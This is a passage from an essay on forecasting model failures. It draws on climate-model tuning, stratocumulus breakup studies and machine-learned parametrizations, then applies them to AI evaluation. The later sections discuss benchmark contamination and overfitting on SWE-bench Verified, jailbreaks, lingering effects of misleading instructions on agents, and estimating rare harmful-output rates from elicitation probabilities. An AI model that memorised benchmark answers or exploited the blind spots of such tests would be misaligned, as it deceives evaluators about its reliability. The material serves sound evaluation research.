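*History matching* relies on that second kind of evidence. The modeller discards parameter values that cannot be right instead of looking for the best set.

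The modeller begins with a plausible range for each parameter and runs the model at a sample of points within those ranges. There are too many combinations to run them all, so the next step is to train an *emulator*, a fast statistical model that predicts the climate model's output for the untried combinations and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. A standard measure then compares each prediction with the reference:

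I(λ) = |z − m(λ)| / √(σ_z² + σ_m² + σ_s²)

Here z is the reference value, from observations or a large-eddy simulation, and m(λ) is the emulator's prediction for the parameter values λ. The three σ terms are the uncertainty in the reference, the uncertainty in the emulator, and the amount of error the modeller will tolerate because the formula is approximate. Modellers commonly discard any λ that gives an I above 3.

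Suppose the reference cloud cover is 0.30 and each σ is 0.02, so the denominator is about 0.035. The modeller discards parameter values that give a cloud cover of 0.42, because they score about 3.5, but keeps those that give 0.38, because they score about 2.3. The modeller then runs the model again within the remaining region, trains a better emulator, adds further tests and repeats the process.

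Sometimes no parameter values remain. For example, a convection formula might need slow entrainment to match the clouds over land and fast entrainment to match those over the sea, so no single value fits both. Balaji and colleagues treat having no values left as a sign of structural error, which means that the modeller has to change the formula itself. An ordinary search for the best fit would have returned a compromise value without revealing the error.

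The result depends on the tolerance. In the example above, raising σ_s from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the discarded values' score to about 2.4, which is low enough to keep them. A modeller who sets a generous tolerance can therefore retain a bad formula, although the tolerance is at least a stated number that others can dispute.

In HighTune, this procedure changed the clouds' effect on absorbed sunlight about as much as laborious hand tuning towards the same target had. Hourdin, Roehrig and colleagues (2020) showed that first narrowing the ranges in a single column helps with tuning the global model. Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, applied the method to a global atmosphere model. None of this protects against an error that doesn't show up in any of the cases the modeller chose to test.

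### CESM2 and the last ice age

The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2) contained an error of that sort. It reproduced today's climate well, but *Perturbing parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change* (Duffy, Medeiros and colleagues, 2023) gives its climate sensitivity as 5.1 °C, while models of its generation averaged 3.9 °C.

Twentieth-century warming could not show whether a sensitivity of 5.1 °C was too high, since strong aerosol cooling can mask a strong response to carbon dioxide. The last ice age was a better test because there was no industrial pollution. Carbon dioxide was lower then, and ice sheets covered much of the northern continents. At the coldest point, roughly 20,000 years ago, the planet was about 4 to 7 °C colder than now, according to an older estimate that Mauritsen reproduces. A model that reacts too strongly to carbon dioxide should make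 the ice age too cold, as CESM2 did.

Jiang Zhu and colleagues responded in 2022 with PaleoCalibr, a version they calibrated against the ancient climate. According to Duffy and colleagues, it removes an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals in clouds and uses shorter time steps to calculate how droplets and crystals form. Its climate sensitivity is lower than the standard version's.

Cloud ice has this influence because liquid droplets generally reflect more sunlight than the same amount of water does as ice. When a cold cloud warms, some of its ice is replaced by liquid, which makes the cloud brighter and slows further warming. This effect is weaker in a model with too little cloud ice, and it also weakens as the ice disappears. In a 150-year CESM2 simulation with four times the carbon dioxide, it went from −1.25 watts per square metre per degree in the first 15 years to −0.02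 in the last 15. A modeller who checked the clouds only under present conditions would miss this change.

The total *cloud feedback* is the extra energy that changes in clouds add for each degree of warming. It was 0.36 watts per square metre per degree in PaleoCalibr's atmosphere and 0.56 in the more recent standard atmosphere that Duffy and colleagues used for most of their runs. The cloud-ice changes may not account for the whole difference, because PaleoCalibr also has a coarser grid, a few different parameter values and the atmospheric composition of 1850 instead of 2000.

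Differences of this size matter because of the way feedback enters the formula for climate sensitivity:

sensitivity = F/(a − c)

F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, c is the cloud feedback, and a is the energy the planet would lose per degree of warming if clouds did not change. Duffy and colleagues calculated the sensitivity for three set-ups of the model while holding F and a fixed. Their results imply that F is about 3.2 and a is about 1.6. A cloud feedback of 0.96 gives a sensitivity of 5.1 °C, 0.72 gives 3.7 °C, and 0.56 gives 3.1 °C. A small error in c changes the sensitivity more when c is closer to a.

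Better parameter values would probably not have prevented the problem. Cloud feedback rose by 0.27 between the previous version of the atmosphere model and the one in CESM2, and Duffy and colleagues estimated that changed parameter values explained only 0.01 of that rise. Their statistical estimate has a typical error of 0.13, so the true share could be somewhat larger. A cleaner comparison is between two later versions with identical parameter values. The feedback fell from 0.81 to 0.56 between them, so changes in the model's structure must have caused the drop.

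They also ran the atmosphere model 262 times, varying 45 parameters at once, and kept the 206 runs whose energy balance was not too far from the default. The cloud feedbacks of these runs spanned 1.22 watts per square metre per degree, and runs with small errors in their present-day clouds were spread widely across that range. Selecting the runs with the best present-day clouds would therefore have revealed little about how those clouds would respond to warming.

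The ice age is a less useful test for PaleoCalibr than it was for CESM2, because PaleoCalibr's developers used it for calibration. An independent check would need another climate, such as the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. Ancient climates are hard to measure, and a colder world may not test the processes that matter most in a warmer one. The test can reveal a problem with a model, but a model that passes may still be wrong about the future.

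The cycle of the seasons is a less remote source of different conditions, and its swings are large compared with the climate change expected in the next few decades. In *Parameter Uncertainty Quantification in an Idealized GCM with a Seasonal Cycle*, Howland, Dunbar and Schneider (2021) tuned a simplified model to seasonal averages instead of annual ones. This cut the tuning error by up to a factor of ten and narrowed the uncertainty in the parameters by a factor of two to five. However, their "observations" came from the same model, so the test included no structural error.

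### When developers fit models to a benchmark

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. It is useful if models that score higher also do better on other tasks of the same kind. Once developers have fitted models to the benchmark, the models' scores can rise without any improvement on those other tasks.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time a leading benchmark for programming. It contains 500 tasks from public software projects, each based on a real reported problem. The model receives the report and the code, and passes if the change it writes satisfies automatic tests. OpenAI published it in 2024, after programmers had screened an older collection for unclear tasks and unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during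 training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These two faults push the score in opposite directions, so together they can produce compensating errors. Suppose that 50 of the 500 tasks have tests that accept only the original programmer's solution. One model has seen none of the answers and solves 400 of the 450 fair tasks. Another solves only 350 of the fair tasks but has memorized the original solutions to all 50 unfair ones. Both score 80%. On new tasks with fair tests, the first would succeed about 89% of the time and the second about 78%. Like the versions of CM3, the two models perform equally well under the test conditions but differently elsewhere. In this example, a model that had seen no answers could hardly score above 90%, so above that level the benchmark would mainly measure memory.

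Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its answers. If they make 20 versions and release the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. With 500 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.8 percentage points. If the versions are equally good and their chance errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 3 points too high on average. Climate modellers do something similar when they stop changing a parameter once the warming looks right.

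The comparison with climate tuning is imperfect because a climate modeller changes the model that makes the prediction, not the atmosphere, whereas an AI developer changes the system whose behaviour the evaluator is trying to predict. Those changes can improve behaviour on the tests without improving it elsewhere. An evaluator can also make the climate modeller's mistake, by adjusting the shares of use or the grading rules until a forecast agrees with the last release and then citing that agreement as evidence for the next forecast.

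### A different climate for an AI model

Machine-learning researchers usually guard against overfitting by withholding some of their data from training and testing on it. If they withhold 100 tasks at random from a collection of 500, they can detect whether a model has memorised the other 400. But the withheld tasks come from the same projects and have the same length and style as the other 400. This is like tuning a climate model to the 1980s and checking it against the 1990s.

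The equivalent of an ice age would be a set of tasks that differ from the usual tests in a way that matters for deployment, but whose right answers the evaluator can still establish. For a programming model, these might be day-long jobs in private code that no developer has trained on. The evaluator would use results from short public tasks to predict the failure rate on the long jobs, and write down the prediction before running them. If the prediction was far off, that would be evidence against the rule used to make it, even if every score on the short tasks was accurate.

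The result of a test depends on how its conditions differ from those used for tuning. With the altered mathematics problems in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, an evaluator who had changed only the numbers and names, and not the reasoning required, would have been too optimistic about the method.

Such a test also becomes less informative if developers see the results and train their next model to do better on the same tasks. Those tasks then become part of the tuning, as the ice age did for PaleoCalibr. The evaluator would have to keep the tasks private, report little detail about failures, and prepare new kinds of tasks for later models.

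Hourdin and colleagues suggest that climate centres publish two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. AI developers could similarly train two versions of a model to the same benchmark score in different ways and run both on the unfamiliar tasks. If their failure rates differed widely, the benchmark score would be too weak a basis for a forecast about either version.

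## When the unresolved process takes over

When two equally well-tuned models are run in new conditions, how far they disagree depends largely on how much the approximated process affects the result. A modest error in a cloud formula does little harm while clouds contribute little, but it can ruin the forecast if conditions change until clouds dominate.

### How feedback magnifies a small error

In a feedback, an effect adds to its own cause. Suppose extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1 °C if clouds stayed as they are, and each degree of warming changes the clouds in a way that adds another g degrees. The number g is the *gain*. The first degree adds g, that extra warming adds g × g, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

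1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

At a gain of 0.1, the total warming is 1.11 °C. If the modeller has underestimated the gain by 0.05, the true figure is 1.18 °C, a difference of only 0.07 °C. At a gain of 0.7, the total is 3.33 °C, and the same mistake raises it to 4.0 °C. The error in degrees is about ten times as large, although the cloud formula is equally accurate in both cases.

The formula for climate sensitivity, F/(a − c), has the same form. Dividing top and bottom by a gives F/a multiplied by 1/(1 − c/a), so the gain is c/a. The gain is between about 0.35 and 0.6 for the set-ups that Duffy and colleagues compared.

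At a gain of 1, each round of warming is as large as the last, so the total has no limit. Above 1, the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Real climates do not warm for ever, because the gain changes as the climate does, but the formula treats the gain as constant and so fails here. A small push can then move the climate into a different state. To predict where it will settle, a modeller has to know how clouds behave in that new state, for which nobody has tuned the model.

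### Clouds that cool from the top

The large sheets of stratocumulus over the subtropical oceans could undergo such a change. In *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming*, Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) studied these clouds with a large-eddy simulation of a patch of ocean like those off California or Peru in summer.

Stratocumulus depends on cooling from above, unlike the many clouds that form when sunlight heats the surface and warm air rises. Droplets at the top of the cloud emit infrared radiation upwards very efficiently. Less radiation comes back down, because the air above is dry and fairly transparent, so what reaches the cloud comes from higher, colder air. The cloud top therefore loses heat. The chilled air sinks to the sea, picks up moisture and carries it back up to the cloud. Turbulence at the cloud top also draws in warm,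 dry air from above. If the cooling becomes too weak or the mixing too strong, moisture from the sea stops reaching the cloud and it breaks up.

Carbon dioxide weakens the cooling because it makes the air above the cloud more opaque. The radiation that reaches the cloud top then comes from lower, warmer air and is stronger. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that has the same effect. A warmer sea evaporates more water too, and this vapour releases heat when it condenses, which can strengthen the turbulence and draw more dry air into the cloud.

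The simulated patch was 4.8 km across and a little over 2 km high, with grid points 50 m apart horizontally and 10 m apart vertically. This spacing is fine enough to calculate the main motions inside the cloud layer directly. Earlier simulations of this kind had mostly held the sea temperature fixed, so changes in the clouds could not warm or cool the sea. Here the sea temperature changed with the heat the sea received. The team joined the patch to a single column of air representing the tropics, which control the temperature of the air high above the subtropics. If the patch absorbed more sunlight, the simulation spread the extra energy over the rest of the globe.

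They ran the simulation at a series of carbon dioxide levels, each time until the clouds and the sea had stopped changing. Up to 1,200 parts per million (ppm), about three times the level when the study was done, the cloud sheets thinned slightly but stayed in place. By 1,300 ppm they had broken into scattered cumulus.

| | 400 ppm | 1,200 ppm | 1,300 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | Unbroken sheet | Unbroken sheet | Scattered cumulus |
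| Cooling at cloud top (W/m²) | 74 | 62 | 5 |
| Heat carried off by evaporation (W/m²) | 107 | 121 | 209 |
| Subtropical sea temperature | 17 °C | 21 °C | 32 °C |

The third column would be hard to predict from the first two. Climate scientists usually expect about the same warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide. A modeller who applied that rule to the 4 °C of warming between 400 and 1,200 ppm would predict another 0.3 °C at 1,300 ppm, but the simulated sea warmed by 11 °C.

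There was a better indicator. An older theory of these clouds combines the competing processes in one number:

S = (evaporation / cloud-top cooling) × (cloud thickness / height of cloud top)

The theory predicts that the cloud sheets break up when S passes roughly 0.6. In the simulations S was 0.4 at 400 ppm and 0.7 at 1,200 ppm, so the sheets survived a little beyond that limit. Once they began to break, more sunlight reached the sea, which warmed and evaporated more water. The extra vapour made the air above more opaque and weakened the cooling further. Water vapour accounted for about half of the loss of cooling even before the breakup.

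The breakup warmed the tropical sea by about 8 °C, on top of the ordinary greenhouse warming, and the team took this as an estimate for the whole globe. A rough calculation supports it. Stratocumulus reduces the sunlight absorbed by the surface below by about 110 watts per square metre, and scattered cumulus by about 10. Stratocumulus covers about 6.5% of the Earth, so replacing it with cumulus adds 6.5 watts per square metre averaged over the globe, more than a doubling of carbon dioxide does. At 1.2 °C per watt per square metre, the warming would be 7.8 °C. But the 1.2 comes from the more sensitive climate models, and a value of 0.8 would give about 5 °C.

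The team then started from the broken clouds at 1,600 ppm and lowered the carbon dioxide. The sheets re-formed only below 300 ppm, not at 1,200 ppm, because the warm sea kept evaporation strong and the air above moist. Between those two levels, either kind of cloud can exist at the same amount of carbon dioxide, depending on which came before, an effect called *hysteresis*.

### The uncertain threshold

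This simulation calculated the clouds but approximated the large-scale flow, which was its weak point. Air sinks slowly over the subtropics and presses down on the cloud layer. In climate models, this sinking weakens as the planet warms, which lets the cloud tops rise and cool more effectively. The amount of weakening varies between models, so the team tried three assumptions.

| Weakening of the sinking air, per degree of tropical warming | Sheets break up at about | Sheets re-form below |
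|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 ppm | 300 ppm |
| 1% | 1,400 ppm | 500 ppm |
| 3% | 2,200 ppm | 1,900 ppm |

The assumption about sinking air changes the threshold for the breakup and how hard the breakup is to reverse. In the last case, a modest fall in carbon dioxide would bring the clouds back.

Other climate scientists raised this doubt and others at the time. Hausfather (2019), in *Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds 'tipping point'*, quotes Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University, who would have "low confidence" in the result until other groups and models reproduced it. Kate Marvel of NASA could not imagine a feedback that would cause the breakup earlier. In a few variants of the simulation, the clouds did break up at levels as low as 800 ppm, but the team discounted these because they implied unrealistic flows of energy out of the tropics. CO2 reaches about 1,100 ppm by 2100 in a very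 high emissions scenario, which would require a huge expansion of coal.

In answers to common questions on the website of the Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), which is building a new climate model, the team accepts that they cannot give a precise threshold. Their patch has no seasons or passing weather, and real cloud regions differ in how close they are to breaking up, so the change might come gradually across the globe. They compare their work to the simple models of the 1960s that showed how a planet could lose its oceans to a runaway greenhouse effect. Those models could not give an exact threshold either, but they identified a real mechanism, which very likely operated on Venus.

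The comparison is fair for the mechanism, but stratocumulus loss has no clear example like Venus. The closest is the early Eocene, around 50 million years ago, when the Arctic was free of frost. Climate models need more than 4,000 ppm of carbon dioxide to reproduce this, while reconstructions put the level below 2,000 ppm. A loss of stratocumulus would help explain the gap, but so might other model errors.

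Ordinary climate models don't show the stratocumulus breakup, even in runs with 9,000 ppm of CO2, but this is only weak evidence against it. CliMA points out that these models produce far too little stratocumulus in today's climate, so less of it can disappear, and any feedback from its loss will be too weak. A parametrization can miss a sudden change because it doesn't represent the process that causes it.

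### Later tests of the breakup

In *Exploring subtropical stratocumulus multiple equilibria using a mixed-layer model*, Salazar and Tziperman (2022) replaced the two million grid points with a short set of equations that treat the air below the cloud top as one well-mixed layer. If the mixing is too weak to connect the cloud with the sea, the model switches to two separate layers. The cloud sheets broke up at around 1,750 ppm of CO2 and returned at 500 ppm.

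A model this simple runs quickly, so they could turn off one process at a time. When they held the opacity of the air above the cloud constant, the cloud sheets survived even at 10,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. This supports the idea that carbon dioxide destroys the clouds by weakening the cooling at their tops. Without the effect of water vapour on opacity, the breakup needed more than twice as much carbon dioxide. Cutting the link between cloud cover and sea temperature hardly changed the result. The clouds still broke up abruptly with both feedbacks off, although the original team had considered these feedbacks crucial.

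That disagreement is hard to settle with this model, because its switch between two sets of equations partly builds in an abrupt change. Its threshold is not an independent check on the earlier simulations either, because Salazar and Tziperman say in the version published in 2023 that they tuned several parameters to agree with those simulations. The model is more useful for showing how uncertain the threshold is. Neither the efficiency with which the cloud draws in dry air nor the speed at which it rains out is well known. Doubling the first lowered the threshold by nearly 2,000 ppm, and changing the second tenfold moved it by about as much.

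Singer (2024), in *The role of small-scale cloud, aerosol, and radiation processes for Earth's climate*, built another simple model and also found a critical level of carbon dioxide and hysteresis. Singer then put the same theory of cloud breakup into a global climate model, replacing its usual cloud-cover formula. In preliminary results, quadrupling the carbon dioxide shrank the regions of stratocumulus. This is closer to the gradual loss the original team thought possible than to a single global jump. Singer worked in Schneider's group, so this does not fully meet Dessler's request for confirmation by others.

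The mechanism has therefore held up in several models, while its threshold could still lie almost anywhere above 1,000 ppm or so.

### Cells the size of clouds

A parametrization can also fail in today's climate if the grid changes. Arakawa and Schubert's scheme needs cells that contain many clouds. On a very fine grid, each cloud spans many cells and the model can calculate it directly. Modellers call the range between these extremes the *grey zone*, where cells are about the size of the clouds and neither approach works properly.

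Averages become less reliable as grid cells shrink. Suppose a cell 100 km wide contains 100 clouds on average, in random positions. The actual number will typically be within about ten of that, so a formula that always assumes 100 does well. In the same weather, a cell 10 km wide contains one cloud on average, but it has none about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. A formula that always supplies the heating from one cloud is usually wrong for a cell this small, even though it is right on average.

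The cell's average temperature also stops being a good approximation of the temperature between the clouds. If a plume is 1 °C warmer than its surroundings and covers 3% of the cell, the average is only 0.03 °C too high. If it covers half the cell, the average is 0.5 °C too high, and a modeller who compares the plume with the average calculates only half of its true buoyancy. The grid is also now fine enough for the model to simulate some rising air directly, so it can count the same cloud twice, once in the resolved motion and once in the formula.

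The zone lies at different grid spacings for different clouds. According to Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, a model can treat thunderstorms explicitly at a grid spacing of about 4 km, but it needs a spacing of a few hundred metres for the eddies that form shallow clouds. Kilometre-scale models are therefore only a partial remedy, because their grids are still too coarse for those eddies.

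### Storms that span many columns

Thunderstorms often form groups much larger than a grid cell. Rain drags down cold air, which spreads along the ground and lifts warm air several kilometres away, setting off the next storm. A convection scheme treats each column separately, so only the resolved flow can carry this effect from one column to the next.

The largest example is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy rain thousands of kilometres wide that travels eastward through the tropics over several weeks. Rasp and colleagues ran a climate model of an idealised, ocean-covered world. With a conventional convection scheme, the oscillation was largely missing. When they instead placed a small cloud model, made up of eight columns each 4 km wide, inside every grid cell, a much more realistic pattern appeared.

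The team also trained a neural network to imitate the small cloud models. The network used data from one column at a time and had no memory of earlier steps, yet it produced a similar eastward-moving pattern. This suggests that ignoring neighbouring columns was not why the conventional scheme failed. At least in this model, the resolved winds could organise the storms as long as the formula responded correctly to the conditions within each column. The resolved winds can do much less to organise smaller groups of storms, which may stretch over only two or three cells.

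### Learned formulas in a warmer climate

Neural networks and similar methods can imitate complicated cloud processes well, so modellers have tried using them as parametrizations. They usually start with an *offline* test, which scores the parametrization on recorded inputs. In a *coupled* test, the parametrization runs inside the climate model, and its outputs change the inputs it receives next. A parametrization can pass both tests in the climate that supplied its training data and still fail in a warmer one.

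O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) tested this in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* by training a random forest to copy an existing convection scheme, a descendant of Arakawa and Schubert's. The test was unusually clear because they knew the right answer in every climate. A random forest sorts each new input into groups of similar training examples and returns the average of their outputs, so it cannot predict anything outside the range of those outputs.

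R², a measure of predictive skill, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always gives the average. In the climate that supplied the training data, the program's R² was 0.82 for heating and drying and 0.95 for rainfall. When run inside the climate model, the program reproduced average temperatures to within about 0.3 °C.

They then used the same program in a world 6.5 °C warmer. It had no skill at predicting the heating from convection within about 25° of the equator, and the model's changes in tropical rainfall were wrong and much too large. The tropics were now hotter than anything in the training data, and their storms reached higher.

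Training on the warm climate instead gave a program that worked in both climates. The warm world has cooler regions away from the equator that resemble the colder world's tropics, so the training data already included similar conditions. O'Gorman and Dwyer confirmed this by training the program only on the parts of the warm world more than 25° from the equator. It still predicted the colder world's tropics well but failed in the warm world's own tropics. The program worked where its training data included similar air, even if that air came from a different part of the globe.

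Rasp and colleagues found much the same with their neural network. It was trained on about 140 million examples, and simulations using it stayed stable for years. When they warmed the whole ocean by 4 °C, the band of heating around the equator became blurred and unrealistic patterns appeared lower in the atmosphere. A network trained only on the warmer world worked at the equator of the cooler one but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. A network trained on half a year of data from each world worked in both, and at the temperatures in between.

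However, going outside the training range did not always cause failure. The first network performed well with a patch of ocean up to 3 °C warmer than any in its training data, but failed under a uniform warming of 4 °C.

### Inputs that keep their range

One remedy is to describe the air in terms that change less as it warms. Air that is 4 °C warmer can hold roughly 30% more water vapour, so the amount of vapour often goes beyond the range in the training data, but relative humidity still lies mostly between 0 and 100%. A method that Tom Beucler and other researchers published in 2024 therefore gives the formula relative humidity and the buoyancy of a rising plume instead of raw humidity and temperature.

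In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) let a neural network find suitable quantities. One part of the network compresses each column of air into a few numbers at each height. Training penalises this part if the distribution of those numbers differs between the present climate and a warmer one. A second part learns to predict the effects of clouds and rain from these numbers, using correct answers from the present climate only. The method therefore needs data on the state of the air in a warmer climate, but not on the effects of clouds and rain there.

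They tested the approaches on simulations with the sea 4 °C warmer, and averaged the R² scores over all the quantities the network had to predict:

| Inputs | Present climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature and humidity | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and plume buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The hand-chosen inputs recover a little over 40% of the skill that the raw version loses, and CERA recovers nearly 60%. CERA also does best with the heaviest rain, which the raw version predicts too often, but it is weaker near the surface in the tropics. When Liu and O'Gorman repeated the comparison with heating from radiation included, CERA did about as well in the warmer climate as the hand-chosen inputs. All these tests were offline, so errors could not build up inside a climate model. CERA also needs examples of warmer air, which usually come from another climate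 model.

Good performance in the present climate is weak evidence that a model will avoid these failures. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* reports on a comparison of AI models of the atmosphere over 1979–2024. Several reproduced the atmosphere's main features, but their results diverged when the organisers warmed the sea uniformly.

Developers may be able to find the weaker formulas without a simulated future. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall. They trained each network on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks that did better on the seasonal test also did better on the 40-year test. This helps developers choose between networks, but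 it doesn't show how large the errors will be, and four decades of real warming are a much milder test than 4 °C of warming.

### Warning signs for an evaluator

An evaluator can look for the conditions behind these failures before a forecast about an AI system goes wrong. Inputs outside the fitted range are the easiest to find, because the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answers. O'Gorman and Dwyer used temperatures alone to estimate where their program would stop working. They looked for the latitude at which the warm climate was as hot as the hottest part of the training climate, and got 19° to 24°, close to the actual limit of about 25°. Someone testing an AI agent could compare the length of tasks, the number of tools and the languages in real use with those in the tests. If 8% of real tasks run beyond 50 steps and no test did, the tests provide no direct evidence about that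 8%. The evaluator could also compare combinations of these features, because a suite with long tasks in English and short ones in Welsh does not cover long tasks in Welsh.

The evaluator can also look for a measure whose range stays the same at deployment scale, as the range of relative humidity does in a warmer climate. The failure rate per step might be one. If an agent fails on 0.1% of steps, regardless of what happened on earlier steps, it will fail about 5% of 50-step tasks and 39% of 500-step tasks. But no theory establishes that the rate per step stays constant, so the evaluator should at least check that it is the same in 10-step and 50-step tasks before applying it to 500-step tasks.

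A forecast based on averages also needs many separate uses, just as a convection scheme needs many clouds in a cell. Ten thousand requests from different people will usually produce close to the average number of failures, but if they all come from one company's program and use the same template, nearly all may succeed or nearly all may fail. Records of earlier releases can show this loss of *scale separation*. If failures are independent and average 100 a week, about 95% of weeks should have between 80 and 120. Weeks with 20 or 300 suggest that many failures share a cause and that a forecast of the average will hide the bad weeks. Tests have a similar weakness when they are about as long as the behaviour they are meant to catch, because some runs will end halfway through it.

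Gain matters wherever an AI system's output becomes part of its later input. For example, an agent that writes faulty code may build further faults on top of it. To measure the gain, an evaluator can plant one mistake in some runs, leave it out of others and count the extra mistakes that follow directly from it. If each mistake leads directly to 0.7 more on average, the expected total is 3.33, including the planted one. An uncertainty of 0.05 either way in the gain puts that total anywhere between 2.9 and 4.0, so a forecast at a gain of 0.7 needs a much more precise measurement than one at a gain of 0.1.

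The time a disturbance takes to fade is another clue. At a gain of 0.7, about 3% of the original effect remains after ten rounds, while at 0.95 about 60% does. Measuring this requires letting the loop run. An offline test gives the agent a fixed record of earlier steps, which cuts the loop just as fixing the sea temperature did for the clouds. An agent with a low gain may also be part of a larger loop, since groups of agents can tip even when each one looks steady alone.

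Finally, an effect may persist after its cause has gone. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel found this by simulating the same carbon dioxide level from two starting points. An evaluator can similarly compare two copies of an agent on the same task, one starting fresh and the other starting after a period of misleading instructions that have since been withdrawn. If the second copy fails more often, the earlier instructions are still affecting it. It may, for example, have saved them in notes that remain after someone deletes the original message. Suppose such a message arrives at random in 1% of tasks, and its effect lasts for that task and the next 49. About 40% of tasks would then be affected, but an evaluator who counted only the tasks containing the message would expect trouble in 1%.

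## Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Even a test that matches real use perfectly can miss rare failures because it includes far fewer queries. To isolate the effect of size, suppose the queries before and after release come from the same source, in the same mix, and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails on each query with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. With 1,000 tests, the upper limit on p is the roughly 0.3% given earlier, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

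For other test sizes, the limit is approximately 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 299 clean tests for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model that is right 99.9% of the time, which makes 1,000 mistakes in a million uses, with one that is right 99.999% of the time, which makes 10. It would take about 300,000 clean tests to show that a model belongs in the second group.

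A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't estimate the rate itself. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries and one that fails once in ten million would both probably pass 1,000 tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. If the evaluator is unsure whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known test set, shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. The factor is only 1.3 if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, and the odds hardly change if it is between 0.01% and 0.005%.

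Readers cannot always work out even the upper limit from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without a number of trials or a rounding rule does not establish that there were no failures. A reported 0.0% could be a rounded 0.04%, which is 400 failures in a million trials.

### A probability for every query

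Recording only a pass or a fail loses information. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer and one with a one-in-fifty chance will both usually look safe after a single answer. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of drawing a harmful answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For the most cautious of the five models, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 18%.

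Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly wrote one specific harmful sentence for each topic and calculated the probability that the model would produce it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's words gives the exact figure. This takes a single pass through the model, even if the probability is one in a trillion. But it doesn't count other wordings of the same information.

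### Fitting the line

The next step is to see how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches, so Q(1,000) marks off the top 0.1%. Q(n) is also a rough forecast for the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. The evaluator ranks the queries by score and takes the ten highest. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should reach the top score, two in 1,000 the next, and so on. The evaluator then plots the ten scores against the logarithm of these shares, fits a straight line, and extends it to rarer queries. Any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so the extended line can never give a probability above 100%.

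If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In a hypothetical case, the top-1% query has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top-0.1% query has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast then reduces −log p by a third of its current value for each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Chance that it draws the behaviour |
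|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

An evaluator who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But an evaluator who looked at each query's probability of failure would see the highest probability rising quickly as more queries were added.

*Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. The first has a highest possible value. In the second, the probability of larger values falls so slowly that a new record can far exceed the old one. The third, the Gumbel distribution, lies between them, and its upper tail gives the straight line.

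An evaluator cannot tell from the theory which type applies. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where errors fall along a similar line as developers add computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but only the tests can show whether it is reliable.

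### Three forecasts

The same line gives three different forecasts. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table.

The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To find it, the evaluator starts from that threshold on the line and reads off the number of queries. In the invented case, the line reaches 10% at about 2.6 million queries, so about one query in 2.6 million would produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time. This forecast is useful to someone worried about a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that works reliably enough for people to share it.

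The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

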